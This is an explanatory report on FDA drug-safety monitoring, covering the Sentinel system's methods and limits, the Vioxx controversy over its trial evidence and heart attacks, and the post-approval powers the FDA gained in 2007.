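Those reports couldn't show whether dabigatran was more dangerous than warfarin, because doctors had more reason to report bleeding with a new, much-publicised drug than with one long known to cause it. The FDA therefore used Mini-Sentinel, Sentinel's pilot, to compare people who had just started one drug or the other. In 2012 it announced that bleeding in the gut and brain did not appear to be more common with dabigatran.

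This was good evidence that the surge in reports did not reflect a similar rise in risk. But the analysis did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. If doctors gave the new drug mainly to younger and healthier people, that could have hidden a real harm.

Suppose that each year 1% of warfarin patients under 75 and 4% of those 75 or older have a bleed in the gut, and that dabigatran raises the risk by a quarter in both groups, to 1.25% and 5%. If a third of dabigatran users and two-thirds of warfarin users are 75 or older, the overall rates are 2.5% on dabigatran and 3% on warfarin. Dabigatran then looks safer, even though it raises the risk of bleeding at every age.

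The FDA later did a larger study of Medicare patients that adjusted for such differences, and announced the results in 2014. Patients on dabigatran had fewer strokes, less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths than those on warfarin, but more major bleeding in the gut, which the first comparison had not shown. The later results still supported keeping dabigatran on sale, though the number of bleeding reports alone might have cast doubt on that decision.

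### Repeated looks at accumulating data

If analysts wait until a million people have taken a drug before testing for a harm, many patients may suffer it in the meantime. Testing every few months could reveal the harm sooner, but each test is another chance for a random cluster of cases to look like a real effect.

With the usual 5% threshold, a single test of a harmless drug has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Two tests on separate data have a 9.75% chance of at least one false alarm. If the second test uses the data from the first plus an equal amount of new data, the chance is lower, at 8.3%, because the two results tend to agree. The chance of a false alarm keeps rising with more tests.

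Sequential testing sets a stricter threshold for each look at the data, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole series stays at 5%. The table shows the simplest version, with equally spaced looks and the same threshold each time.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm at the usual 5% threshold | Threshold that keeps the overall chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
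| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The stricter threshold delays detection of some real harms. If analysts expect 16 heart attacks by a given look, a single test would raise an alarm at about 24, whereas a plan with ten looks would require about 27. They could also start with a very strict threshold and relax it later, which makes early false alarms unlikely but means that only a large increase in risk would trigger an early warning.

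Sentinel's standard tools can now repeat an analysis as new records arrive. Some analyses compare each patient's risk soon after a dose with the same patient's risk at another time, which removes the effect of differences between patients that stay constant over time. The Sentinel Operations Center describes a demonstration with Covid-19 treatments and a general protocol for future studies. Monitoring continues until the results justify follow-up or suggest that no further action is needed.

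### When the FDA can require a company to do a study

Sentinel's main database and standard tools make up the Active Risk Identification and Analysis (ARIA) system. Before the FDA can require a manufacturer to study a serious risk after approval, it must find that adverse-event reports and ARIA would not be sufficient. If ARIA is sufficient, the FDA plans to do the study itself. To require a clinical trial, the FDA must also find that an observational study by the manufacturer would not be sufficient.

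Sentinel System (2024) cites a review of 330 safety concerns that the FDA considered between 2016 and 2021. The agency judged ARIA insufficient for 197 of them, or 59.6%. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* adds 134 such decisions from 2022 to 2024, all but nine made before the drug's approval. The FDA generally records why ARIA is insufficient only when it requires the company to do a study, which it usually does at approval. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often ARIA can answer a question that arises once a drug is on sale.

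Even when ARIA is sufficient, an answer can take years. The FDA approved ustekinumab (Stelara) for Crohn's disease in September 2016 and chose ARIA to study serious infections in patients taking it for that disease. The study finished seven or eight years later, and the FDA concluded that the existing warning was adequate. Of 12 drugs with ARIA studies planned at approval, seven were still having their users counted to see whether a study was feasible.

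### What insurance claims leave out

Insurers collect claims to pay bills, so a claim may show that a patient had a liver test but not the result. The Sentinel Operations Center lists the most common reasons for finding ARIA insufficient between 2022 and 2024, excluding concerns about unexpected harms in pregnancy. More than one reason can apply to the same concern.

| Reason | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
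| Missing structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Diagnosis codes cannot identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| No validated method of finding the condition from codes | 25 |
| The necessary details are in doctors' notes | 25 |
| Patients' records cover too short a period | 25 |
| The study needs another data source that is unavailable | 21 |

A shortage of patients was the reason in only three cases. The database's records are short, averaging only 3.5 person-years per patient identifier. This is a particular problem for cancer, which may take many years to develop.

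Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) is a rare and often fatal brain infection that some drugs make more likely. Researchers had developed a way to find cases in insurance claims, and 90% of the patients it identified had the disease. The FDA still wanted a more precise definition, based on medical charts or tested in patients with multiple sclerosis, for whom the drugs were intended. If a study found only ten cases, one would probably be wrong, which could greatly affect a comparison of two small numbers.

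Sentinel has linked claims to electronic health records for about 25 million people to fill some of these gaps. These records can include laboratory results, vital signs and sometimes doctors' notes. Software for reading the notes works better for some conditions than for others. One method scored 0.77 for suicide attempts but only 0.31 for sleep-related behaviours. The score combines the share of cases the method finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

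The linked records cover far fewer people than the claims database, so they are less useful for studying rare harms. Analysts can combine the two. For example, if the linked records show that users of a drug smoke more than the comparison group, analysts can estimate how much smoking might have distorted the result of a larger claims-based study.

### Does Sentinel find new harms?

Critics object that Sentinel rarely discovers a harm nobody suspected. The FDA has tried to find such harms with TreeScan, software that tests for an excess of diagnoses among a drug's users at every level from broad categories to individual conditions. By the end of 2025 the agency had used it on eight products.

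The alerts have mostly matched side effects known from trials, or the patients' existing illnesses. For semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, they included nausea but also obesity and sleep apnoea, which many patients probably had before they took it. The FDA investigated alerts from two of the analyses as possible new signals and closed both investigations after a preliminary review.

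The FDA has used Sentinel mainly to test existing suspicions, and defenders say it was built mainly for that, but Congress also asked for a system that could identify new signals. Eight products are too few to show that the method cannot work, especially since the FDA chose widely used drugs and the three pilot analyses excluded cancer and harms in pregnancy. Still, there is no evidence so far that the method finds harms earlier than spontaneous reports do.

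Sentinel's record on testing suspicions is better. After a published report described dangerously low blood sugar in a baby treated with nadolol, a beta-blocker, the FDA used Sentinel to find out how often children received beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. The results, together with other evidence, led to new warnings for the whole class.

The FDA advanced 86 studies between 2022 and 2024. In 17 of them, it concluded, partly from Sentinel's results, that no action was needed. Sentinel studies also contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal. A reassuring result can spare patients a needless warning or the loss of a useful drug, provided the study was large enough to detect a harm that mattered.

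The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, reports 784 completed analyses and 12 label changes since 2016. The ratio would be misleading, because a single study may involve several analyses, and many analyses only describe how doctors use a drug.

### Funding and plans in late 2026

Fees from drug companies pay for part of Sentinel under an agreement that expires in September 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the FDA published a proposed successor for 2028 to 2032 and invited comments until 16 October. Congress must pass new legislation for the agency to keep collecting the fees.

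During the negotiations, the FDA proposed keeping Sentinel's annual operating funds at their previous level. Companies wanted to know more about total spending and why the agency so often found ARIA insufficient. They also argued that their fees should add to the FDA's own budget for Sentinel, not replace it, according to the FDA's minutes of a meeting on 10 December 2025.

The agency also plans to replace the distributed network. It told the companies that Sentinel 3.0 would put all the data on one central platform that FDA staff could search directly. Staff could then get answers faster, but the FDA would have to protect a much larger collection of records and might lose some of the partners' knowledge of their own data.

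In March 2026 the FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026) outlined three contracts for the new system, including one for a broker to obtain and license the data. That month the agency gave Harvard Pilgrim Health Care a contract worth up to $31.7 million to keep the existing system running. HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 75F40126C00029* (2026) lists an initial term ending on 28 September 2026, with a possible one-year extension.

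## Vioxx and the dispute over its trial evidence

Sentinel did not exist when Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), and a rise in something as common as heart attacks is hard to detect from spontaneous reports. The evidence against Vioxx came mainly from Merck's own randomised trials. One of these, VIGOR, showed a large difference in heart attacks in 2000, but Merck kept selling the drug until 2004. For much of that time, people argued over whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or the drug in the comparison group prevented them.

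| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx |
| March 2000 | Merck completes the VIGOR trial |
| June 2000 | Merck gives the findings to the FDA |
| 23 November 2000 | The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes VIGOR |
| 8 February 2001 | The FDA's advisers discuss the trial |
| 11 April 2002 | The US label changes |
| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx worldwide |

### Early doubts

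Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and helps platelets form clots, so blocking it can cause stomach bleeding. Vioxx blocks only COX-2, so Merck expected it to be easier on the stomach than the older drugs, though it relieved pain no better.

Merck's scientists saw a possible drawback before the drug went on sale. If older painkillers prevented some heart attacks by acting on platelets, patients taking Vioxx would have more heart attacks than patients taking those drugs. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist and former Merck consultant, described the company's internal discussions to the US Senate Finance Committee at its 2004 hearing, *FDA, Merck and Vioxx*. He said the scientists discussed the problem in November 1996. In early 1997 they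 considered trial designs that would exclude people with weak hearts, and one warned that heart attacks in a trial without aspirin could "kill the drug".

The trials Merck submitted for approval were too small to show whether Vioxx raised cardiovascular risk. An FDA reviewer, Lourdes Villalba, noted cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, in 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx and 1 of 412 on placebo. The relative risk is about 3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 23. Villalba wrote that a larger database would be needed. Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reports that the varying doses and lengths of treatment also made the results hard to interpret. Singh argued that the FDA should have waited for a larger study, because doctors already had nearly 30 similar painkillers to choose from.

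### The VIGOR trial

Merck ran VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) to show that Vioxx was safer for the stomach. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, describes the trial, which enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. The investigators randomly assigned each patient to take either 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, or 1,000 mg of naproxen a day. The trial had no placebo group. It excluded patients who needed aspirin and anyone who had had a heart attack in the previous year. Half the patients were followed for nine months or more.

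During the trial, the board that monitored patients' safety saw more cardiovascular events in one group and recommended adjudication: a committee would review the records and decide whether each event met the definition. The committee did not know which drug each patient had taken. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001) reports that the committee reviewed 98 cases and confirmed serious clotting events in 65 patients. The relative risk with Vioxx was 2.38 (1.39–4.00).

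| Outcome in VIGOR | Vioxx (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ulcers, bleeds and similar stomach events | 56 | 121 |
| The most serious of these stomach events | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attacks, full count | 20 | 4 |
| Patients with a confirmed serious clotting event | 45 | 20 |

The Vioxx group had 21 fewer of the most serious stomach events than the naproxen group, but 25 more patients with a serious clotting event, a category that includes heart attacks and most strokes. For a patient choosing between the two drugs at these doses, the trade-off was the same whether Vioxx caused clots or naproxen prevented them.

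### The missing heart attacks

The published article gave heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% with Vioxx and 0.1% with naproxen, and presented the difference as a reduction with naproxen. The percentages came from 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group, not 20. In December 2005 the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, published the counts both ways:

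| | Without the three heart attacks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks, Vioxx against naproxen | 17 against 4 | 20 against 4 |
| Relative risk, all patients | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| Relative risk, patients with no recognised need for aspirin | 2.25 (0.63–10.02) | 3.00 (0.91–12.78) |

The three heart attacks changed the overall result only slightly, but they mattered more for a claim that could reassure most Vioxx users. Bombardier and colleagues reported no significant difference in heart attacks between the drugs after excluding the roughly 4% of patients who met the FDA's criteria for taking aspirin to protect the heart but were not taking it. Those patients had 38% of the heart attacks.

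Even with the missing cases added, the confidence interval for those patients includes 1, but a non-significant result based on so few heart attacks was weak evidence of safety. Mukherjee and colleagues used the larger set of adjudicated clotting events and reported a relative risk of 1.89 (1.03–3.45) for the same patients.

Merck said that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Curfman and colleagues replied, in effect, that the authors had time to add them. A company memo of 5 July 2000, which emerged in litigation, showed that at least two authors knew of the heart attacks four and a half months before publication. Someone had also deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before submission. Eleven authors from outside Merck defended the article in 2006, but the journal stood by its expression of concern.

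The omission misled the journal's readers, but it can't explain the FDA's response, because the agency knew about all 20 heart attacks by August 2000 and published the full count in February 2001.

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to produce a relative risk of 5. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, naproxen would have had to prevent about 40%.

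Some laboratory evidence supported this explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues cited tests in which naproxen reduced platelet clumping by 93%, about the same as low-dose aspirin. But Singh pointed out that aspirin disables the enzyme in platelets permanently, while naproxen's effect is temporary and incomplete, so naproxen should protect the heart less than aspirin.

Vioxx could also plausibly have caused harm by making clots more likely. COX-2, the enzyme it blocks, helps the body make prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and stops platelets from clumping. Vioxx reduced prostacyclin without affecting the platelets' own clotting signals. Both explanations could be partly true.

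VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and colleagues compared its Vioxx patients with placebo patients from four aspirin trials. The annual heart attack rate was 0.74% in the Vioxx group and 0.52% in the placebo patients. Mukherjee's team took this as a sign that Vioxx might promote clotting, but acknowledged that rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of heart attack.

The same comparison can support the opposite view. At 0.52% a year, each group in VIGOR should have had about 14 heart attacks. The Vioxx group had six more than that and the naproxen group ten fewer, so the naproxen result was more surprising.

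A large trial of Vioxx against placebo would have ruled out naproxen as an explanation for any difference in heart attacks. In the control groups of Merck's arthritis trials, the typical rate was 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 30,000 patient-years, such as 10,000 patients for three years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. Enrolling patients at higher risk would have given an answer sooner, but it would have exposed them to the suspected harm.

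According to Singh, plans for a 30,000-patient study became public in November 2001, but the study never started. He also cited a press report that a slide prepared for Merck executives said there was "no compelling marketing need" for a cardiovascular study. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) lists a 2002 protocol for such a study, however, so the company did not drop the idea completely.

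### From the advisory meeting to the new label

At a February 2001 meeting, the FDA's arthritis advisers suggested that cardiovascular problems could offset Vioxx's benefit to the stomach, according to Pink Sheet. Singh told the Senate hearing that the FDA's reviewers did not think naproxen could explain a fivefold difference.

Merck had a lot at stake in how the trial was interpreted. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, notes that between August 2000 and August 2001 the company was marketing Vioxx aggressively and seeking FDA approval for its use in rheumatoid arthritis as well. Merck continued to claim a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" in its press releases, which the FDA called "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter to the company in September 2001.

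The label changed in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the findings. The heart-attack results went under "Precautions", not the more prominent "Warnings". Singh blamed the delay on the FDA's need to negotiate the wording with Merck. Congress addressed this weakness in 2007. David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, testified that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

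### Combining the trials

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies. In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers add the studies in the order their results became available and recalculate the combined result each time, which shows when a pattern emerged. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni and colleagues, 2004) did this for 18 trials of Vioxx in people with arthritis or back pain.

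Before VIGOR, there had been 16 heart attacks among 5,193 trial patients, with no sign of increased risk. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 among 20,742, and the relative risk was 2.30 (1.22–4.33). Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

However, 24 of those 52 heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the combined result is not independent confirmation of that trial. It also mixes comparisons with different drugs. Jüni and colleagues therefore separated the trials by what the control group took, using data up to 2001:

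| Control group | Relative risk of heart attack with Vioxx |
|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 (0.34–3.12) |
| A painkiller other than naproxen | 1.55 (0.55–4.36) |
| Naproxen | 2.93 (1.36–6.33) |

This is the pattern we would expect if naproxen protected the heart and Vioxx had no effect on it. But the comparison with placebo is so imprecise that Vioxx might have reduced heart attacks by two-thirds or tripled them.

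Jüni and colleagues tested whether the relative risk depended on the control group and obtained an interaction p-value of 0.41. If the true relative risk were the same in all three rows, differences at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time. Chance is therefore a reasonable explanation, but the result doesn't show that the three relative risks are equal, because a test based on so few heart attacks could easily miss a real difference. The relative risk against naproxen is 2.8 times the one against placebo, with a rough confidence interval of 0.7 to 11, so these trials alone can't rule out the naproxen explanation.

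Eleven observational studies of naproxen provided better evidence against the claim that its protective effect explained VIGOR's result. Their combined relative risk was 0.86 (0.75–0.99), meaning naproxen users had about 14% fewer heart attacks. If that is naproxen's true effect, VIGOR's relative risk of 5 for Vioxx would fall only to 4.3 when compared with no treatment. Even with the weakest effect of Vioxx compatible with VIGOR (1.68) and the strongest effect of naproxen compatible with these studies (0.75), Vioxx would still raise the risk by 26%.

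Such studies are open to confounding, and many people take painkillers only now and then. Nearly everyone assigned naproxen in VIGOR took it on most days, so it may have protected them more. Studies funded by Merck also showed more protection than the others. Still, naproxen's protective effect seemed unlikely to be large enough to explain the VIGOR results by itself.

Merck's researchers had published two meta-analyses. One found no increase in cardiovascular risk, and the other found an increase only when Vioxx was compared with naproxen. Jüni and colleagues suggested that these analyses diluted the effect by counting strokes and other events together with heart attacks. In Jüni and colleagues' own data, the relative risk was 2.24 for heart attacks and 1.55 for a broader group of cardiovascular events.

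### The placebo-controlled trials

Joseph Ross and colleagues later obtained Merck's trial data through litigation and combined all 30 of its placebo-controlled trials. Because these trials had no naproxen group, they bear directly on whether Vioxx was harmful. The outcome was death from any cause or a cardiovascular event caused by a clot.

| Data available by | Relative risk with Vioxx | p-value |
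|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) | Below 0.001 |

The result for June 2001 is borderline. Sequential testing with five looks at the data would have required a p-value below about 0.016, and even the April 2002 result narrowly misses that threshold. But regulators don't need that much certainty to issue a warning, and by then the data were more consistent with harm than with no effect.

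MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* quotes a Merck spokesman who said that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". All of its authors were working or had worked as consultants for people suing Merck. This work gave them a financial connection to the plaintiffs, as Merck's researchers had to the company, but it also gave them access to the data. Six of the trials were unpublished. According to MDedge, 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before the last one, APPROVe, had never appeared in a public safety analysis.

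### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck began APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx) to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel growths from coming back. About 2,600 people who had had such growths took 25 mg of Vioxx or a placebo, with treatment planned for three years. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that in September 2004 the trial's safety board recommended stopping it because of cardiovascular events. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* gives the first count as 46 clotting events with Vioxx and 26 with placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September, when about two million people were taking it.

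Merck said the risk rose only after 18 months of treatment. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), did not support this. The investigators followed most patients for at least a year after treatment stopped. They counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes with Vioxx, and 34 with placebo. The hazard ratio, which is similar to a relative risk but accounts for when events occur, was 1.79 (1.17–2.73). It did not change much over time, so the increase in risk may have begun early.

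APPROVe was a fairly small trial of people at low risk and was not designed to test heart safety. Singh called its discovery "a lucky break for patients". Its advantage over VIGOR was that it compared Vioxx with a placebo, so no other drug could explain the difference between the groups.

Later evidence about similar drugs also made the naproxen explanation less important. According to the FDA, serious cardiovascular events were more common than with placebo in trials of other COX-2 inhibitors, which fits the idea that blocking COX-2 promotes clotting.

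### Who had the data

Merck had the most complete information. It ran the trials, knew the results of the unpublished ones, and had combined its cardiovascular data as early as September 2000. A senior Merck researcher wrote in a 2000 e-mail that the risk was "clearly there", and the e-mail came to light after the withdrawal. It shows that the company took the risk seriously in private, but not how large the risk was.

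Even researchers named as authors on Merck's trial reports did not always have independent knowledge of the data. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the published results of ADVANTAGE, another large Vioxx trial, left out some deaths. It quotes Jeffrey Lisse, the report's first author, as saying that Merck had designed and run the trial and written the first draft, and that he relied on the cardiovascular data the company gave him.

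The FDA had VIGOR's full results and many trial files that doctors never saw. Villalba later defended the agency, saying it had been reviewing a lot of conflicting data. "We were not asleep at the wheel," she said, according to the Sun Journal. But Graham told the Senate that at a meeting on 22 September 2004, eight days before the withdrawal, none of the FDA managers present thought Vioxx had a safety problem that needed action.

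### How many people did Vioxx harm?

Graham had worked with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente on an observational study of people taking painkillers. In that study, Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death 3.7-fold at high doses and 1.5-fold at lower doses, compared with the similar drug Celebrex. From these results he estimated nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. Using the higher risks from the VIGOR and APPROVe trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000, and said that 30–40% of those people had probably died.

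All such estimates rest on a simple formula:

extra cases = cases expected without the drug × (relative risk − 1)

If a group of users would have had 10,000 heart attacks without Vioxx, a relative risk of 1.5 means 5,000 extra heart attacks, APPROVe's 1.79 means 7,900, and VIGOR's 5 means 40,000. Using VIGOR's figure assumes that naproxen had no effect on heart attack risk and that the ratio applies to patients unlike those in the trial. It also ignores VIGOR's wide confidence interval, whose lower end would give 6,800.

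The number of heart attacks expected without the drug is uncertain too. Jüni and colleagues cite Vioxx users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, more than 40% of whom had a history of cardiovascular disease. These users had heart attacks at eight times the rate of the control patients in the trials. With a relative risk of 2.24, Vioxx would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials, but one for every 70 patients like those in Tennessee.

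Graham called the estimate of 28,000 extremely conservative. It may be too low because Celebrex, the comparison drug, may also raise the risk, which would make Vioxx look safer than it is. The higher range depends more on VIGOR and is less certain, although a total in the tens of thousands is plausible for a drug that some 20 million Americans reportedly took.

Graham's critics within the FDA objected mainly to his conduct and the status of his work. News reports said the agency had called him a maverick who did not follow its protocols, and Graham said a senior manager had dismissed his study as "a scientific rumor". His immediate supervisor had praised the study as excellent, but neither the praise nor these criticisms addressed the assumptions behind its numbers.

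### Missing evidence and disputed evidence

Before March 2000, the main problem was a lack of data. The arthritis trials had recorded only 16 heart attacks, too few to show that Vioxx was dangerous. The FDA could have shortened this period only by requiring a larger trial before approval or soon after.

After VIGOR, there was still no large placebo-controlled trial, and running one would have taken years. APPROVe recruited patients in 2000 and 2001 and produced an answer only in 2004. A trial with 30,000 patients, started as soon as the VIGOR results were known, might have given an answer a year or two sooner.

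The 22-month delay before the label change had a different cause. Doctors needed to know that patients in VIGOR had five times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, and the FDA could have warned them prominently before deciding what explained the difference. Uncertainty about the explanation justified running another trial but did not justify delaying the warning.

Merck had not published all the data from the placebo-controlled trials, so outside researchers lacked this evidence. By April 2002, almost two and a half years before the withdrawal, Merck itself had trial data that pointed to a 39% increase in risk. An increase of that size might have justified a strong warning or a restriction for patients with heart disease, even if it did not yet justify withdrawing Vioxx.

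## The powers the FDA gained in 2007

The FDA and Merck spent 14 months negotiating the 2002 warning about Vioxx and heart attacks, because the agency had no power to order a new label for a drug already on sale. Congress gave it that power in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The Act also lets the FDA restrict how a drug reaches patients, require companies to study a risk, and fine companies that refuse to comply. A new warning should now take about three months, but that period begins only once the FDA decides the label should change.

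### Negotiating the Vioxx label

A company that wants its drug approved has good reason to do what the FDA asks. After approval, the agency's main options used to be withdrawing approval or trying to persuade the manufacturer, according to the National Academies. The federal drug law, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), allows withdrawal if a company doesn't correct a misleading label after written notice. But withdrawing a popular painkiller over the wording of a warning would have been extreme, so the threat was weak.

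Talks over the Vioxx label began in February 2001. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, later testified in the Senate that Merck had rejected several of the FDA's proposals, that the FDA had rejected many of Merck's, and that it could not tell a company "This is how your label has to look" (KFF Health News, *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*). According to Gilhooley's *Vioxx's History and the Need for Better Procedures and Better Testing* (2007), the final label advised caution in patients with heart disease and called the significance of the trial findings "unknown".

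The old label stayed in place until the two sides agreed, so Merck lost nothing by holding out.

### What the Institute of Medicine found

After Vioxx and other controversies, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review how the country monitored drug safety. The institute released its findings in September 2006 and published them as a book the next year. *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) concluded that the FDA had too little money, a poorly functioning culture and unclear legal powers, especially for enforcement. The agency relied on negotiation and public pressure, so the outcome could depend on who was negotiating and on the political climate.

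The institute also criticised the division of work between two FDA offices. The Office of New Drugs reviewed applications and decided what to do about drugs after approval. The Office of Drug Safety, later renamed the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, studied harms in drugs already on sale. It had no formal role in reviewing applications and no authority to act on what it found. If its staff thought a drug needed a warning, they had to convince the office that had approved it.

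The institute described "fierce disagreements" between the offices, according to the trade magazine MM+M. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had examined the FDA's decisions on four drugs and also noted internal disputes over how to handle safety problems.

Staff who approved a drug may be slow to accept that it is more dangerous than they thought. But they know its benefits and trial data well, and an office that looks only for harms might give the benefits too little weight. The institute therefore proposed that the approving office and the safety office share authority over safety decisions after approval, and that a member of the safety office join every team reviewing a new drug.

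The FDA's funding added to the imbalance, because fees from drug companies paid for more than half of its drug centre's budget and the targets attached to those fees mainly rewarded fast approval. The institute wanted Congress to add safety targets and more public funding. HHS later reported that the 2007 Act had authorised more money for drug safety from both fees and taxes.

Congress did not give the FDA's drug-review and safety offices joint authority over the new powers, so the safety office can still be overruled. The FDA must consult both offices about a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). For required studies and label changes, the decision need only come from someone at least as senior as the officials who can approve a drug.

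### New safety information

The FDA must have "new safety information" to require a study or a REMS for a drug already on sale. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* defines this mainly as information about a serious risk that the agency has learned of since approving the drug. If the drug already has a REMS, the term also covers what the FDA has learned since it required or last assessed the programme, including how well the programme works.

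A risk is serious if the event could kill or disable patients, put them in hospital or cause a birth defect, or if patients might need treatment to prevent such an outcome. The evidence can come from trials, adverse-event reports, published research, Sentinel or any other scientific data the FDA considers appropriate.

This threshold is low because the definition covers adverse events "whether or not considered drug related", so the agency doesn't have to prove causation before it acts. A new analysis of old data also qualifies. If the FDA had pooled Merck's existing Vioxx trials in 2001 and found more heart attacks with the drug than with placebo, it could have used that result under today's law without waiting for another trial.

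### Required studies

The FDA can require a study to assess a known serious risk, investigate a signal, or look for an unexpected serious risk that existing data suggest. According to the U.S. Code, those data can come from related drugs, so heart attacks in a trial of one COX-2 inhibitor could justify a study of another. The agency must first find that spontaneous reports and Sentinel are not sufficient for that purpose.

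This power took effect on 25 March 2008, according to FDA's *postmarketing requirements and commitments legislative background*. It covers biological products and prescription drugs approved through a full application, but not generic copies. The FDA distinguishes these required studies from "postmarketing commitments", which a company agrees to carry out but which generally don't meet the legal criteria for a required study.

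A company that receives a requirement must submit a timetable and report regularly on its progress. For a clinical trial, the reports include how many patients have enrolled and when the company expects to finish. The company can appeal against the requirement through the FDA's dispute procedure. If it misses a deadline, it breaks the law unless it shows good cause, and the FDA decides what counts as good cause.

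Had the FDA held this power after VIGOR, it could have required the large cardiovascular trial that Merck considered but never started. A legal deadline could have kept Merck from putting off the trial, but the trial would still have taken years because enough heart attacks had to occur among the participants.

### Ordered label changes

The FDA can start a label change when it learns of new information, including new safety information, that it decides belongs on the label. The current law also covers evidence that a drug is less effective than expected. The agency must notify the manufacturer promptly. If each side then takes all the time it has, the process runs as follows:

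| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The FDA notifies the company |
| 30 | The company proposes new wording or explains why the label should stay the same |
| 60 | Discussions end, unless the FDA extends them |
| 75 | The FDA may order the change it considers appropriate |
| 80 | Last day for the company to appeal within the FDA |
| 90 | The company must submit the ordered wording, unless it has appealed |

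The FDA can shorten these periods if it concludes that a change is necessary to protect public health. Once it approves a new label, it has 21 days to post the text online.

The company can contest both the need for a change and the wording, first in the discussions and then on appeal. The statute sets no time limit for deciding the appeal, and the company isn't in violation while the appeal is pending. If it loses, it has another 15 days to submit the wording. A company could therefore delay a warning well beyond 90 days, though it could no longer prevent one by refusing to agree.

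With these powers, the FDA could have ordered a new Vioxx label by 24 April 2001 if it had notified Merck on 8 February, the day of the advisory meeting. Merck's text would have been due on 9 May, 11 months before the label actually changed. But the FDA had received the VIGOR findings in June 2000, eight months before the meeting. The Act sets no deadline for deciding that a label needs to change, so the same delay could happen today.

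Pink Sheet's *Safety Labeling Change Order Letters* (2011) describes warnings for a whole class of drugs as one of the FDA's biggest problems under the new power. If ten companies sell similar drugs, the agency may have to hold separate discussions with each, and doctors could see different warnings for the same risk until all the discussions finish.

### Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies

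The FDA can require a REMS if it decides the programme is needed to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It must consider how many people are likely to take the drug, how long they will take it, how ill they are, how much it should help them, how serious its harms are, and whether its active ingredient is new.

Some programmes only provide information, such as a guide for patients or letters to doctors. Others include "elements to assure safe use", which can impose restrictions:

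- Doctors or pharmacies may need special training or certification.
- Patients may have to receive the drug in a hospital.
- A pharmacist may need to see a laboratory result before dispensing it.
- Patients may have to undergo monitoring or join a registry.

For example, if a drug damages the liver, the FDA could require a normal liver test before each new supply.

Such restrictions must meet stricter conditions than a label change. The drug must be effective, and its risk must be so serious that the FDA would refuse or withdraw approval without the restrictions. If the drug is already on sale without restrictions, the agency must also find that milder measures would not be enough. The restrictions must not place an undue burden on patients' access, particularly for people with life-threatening illnesses or those in rural areas.

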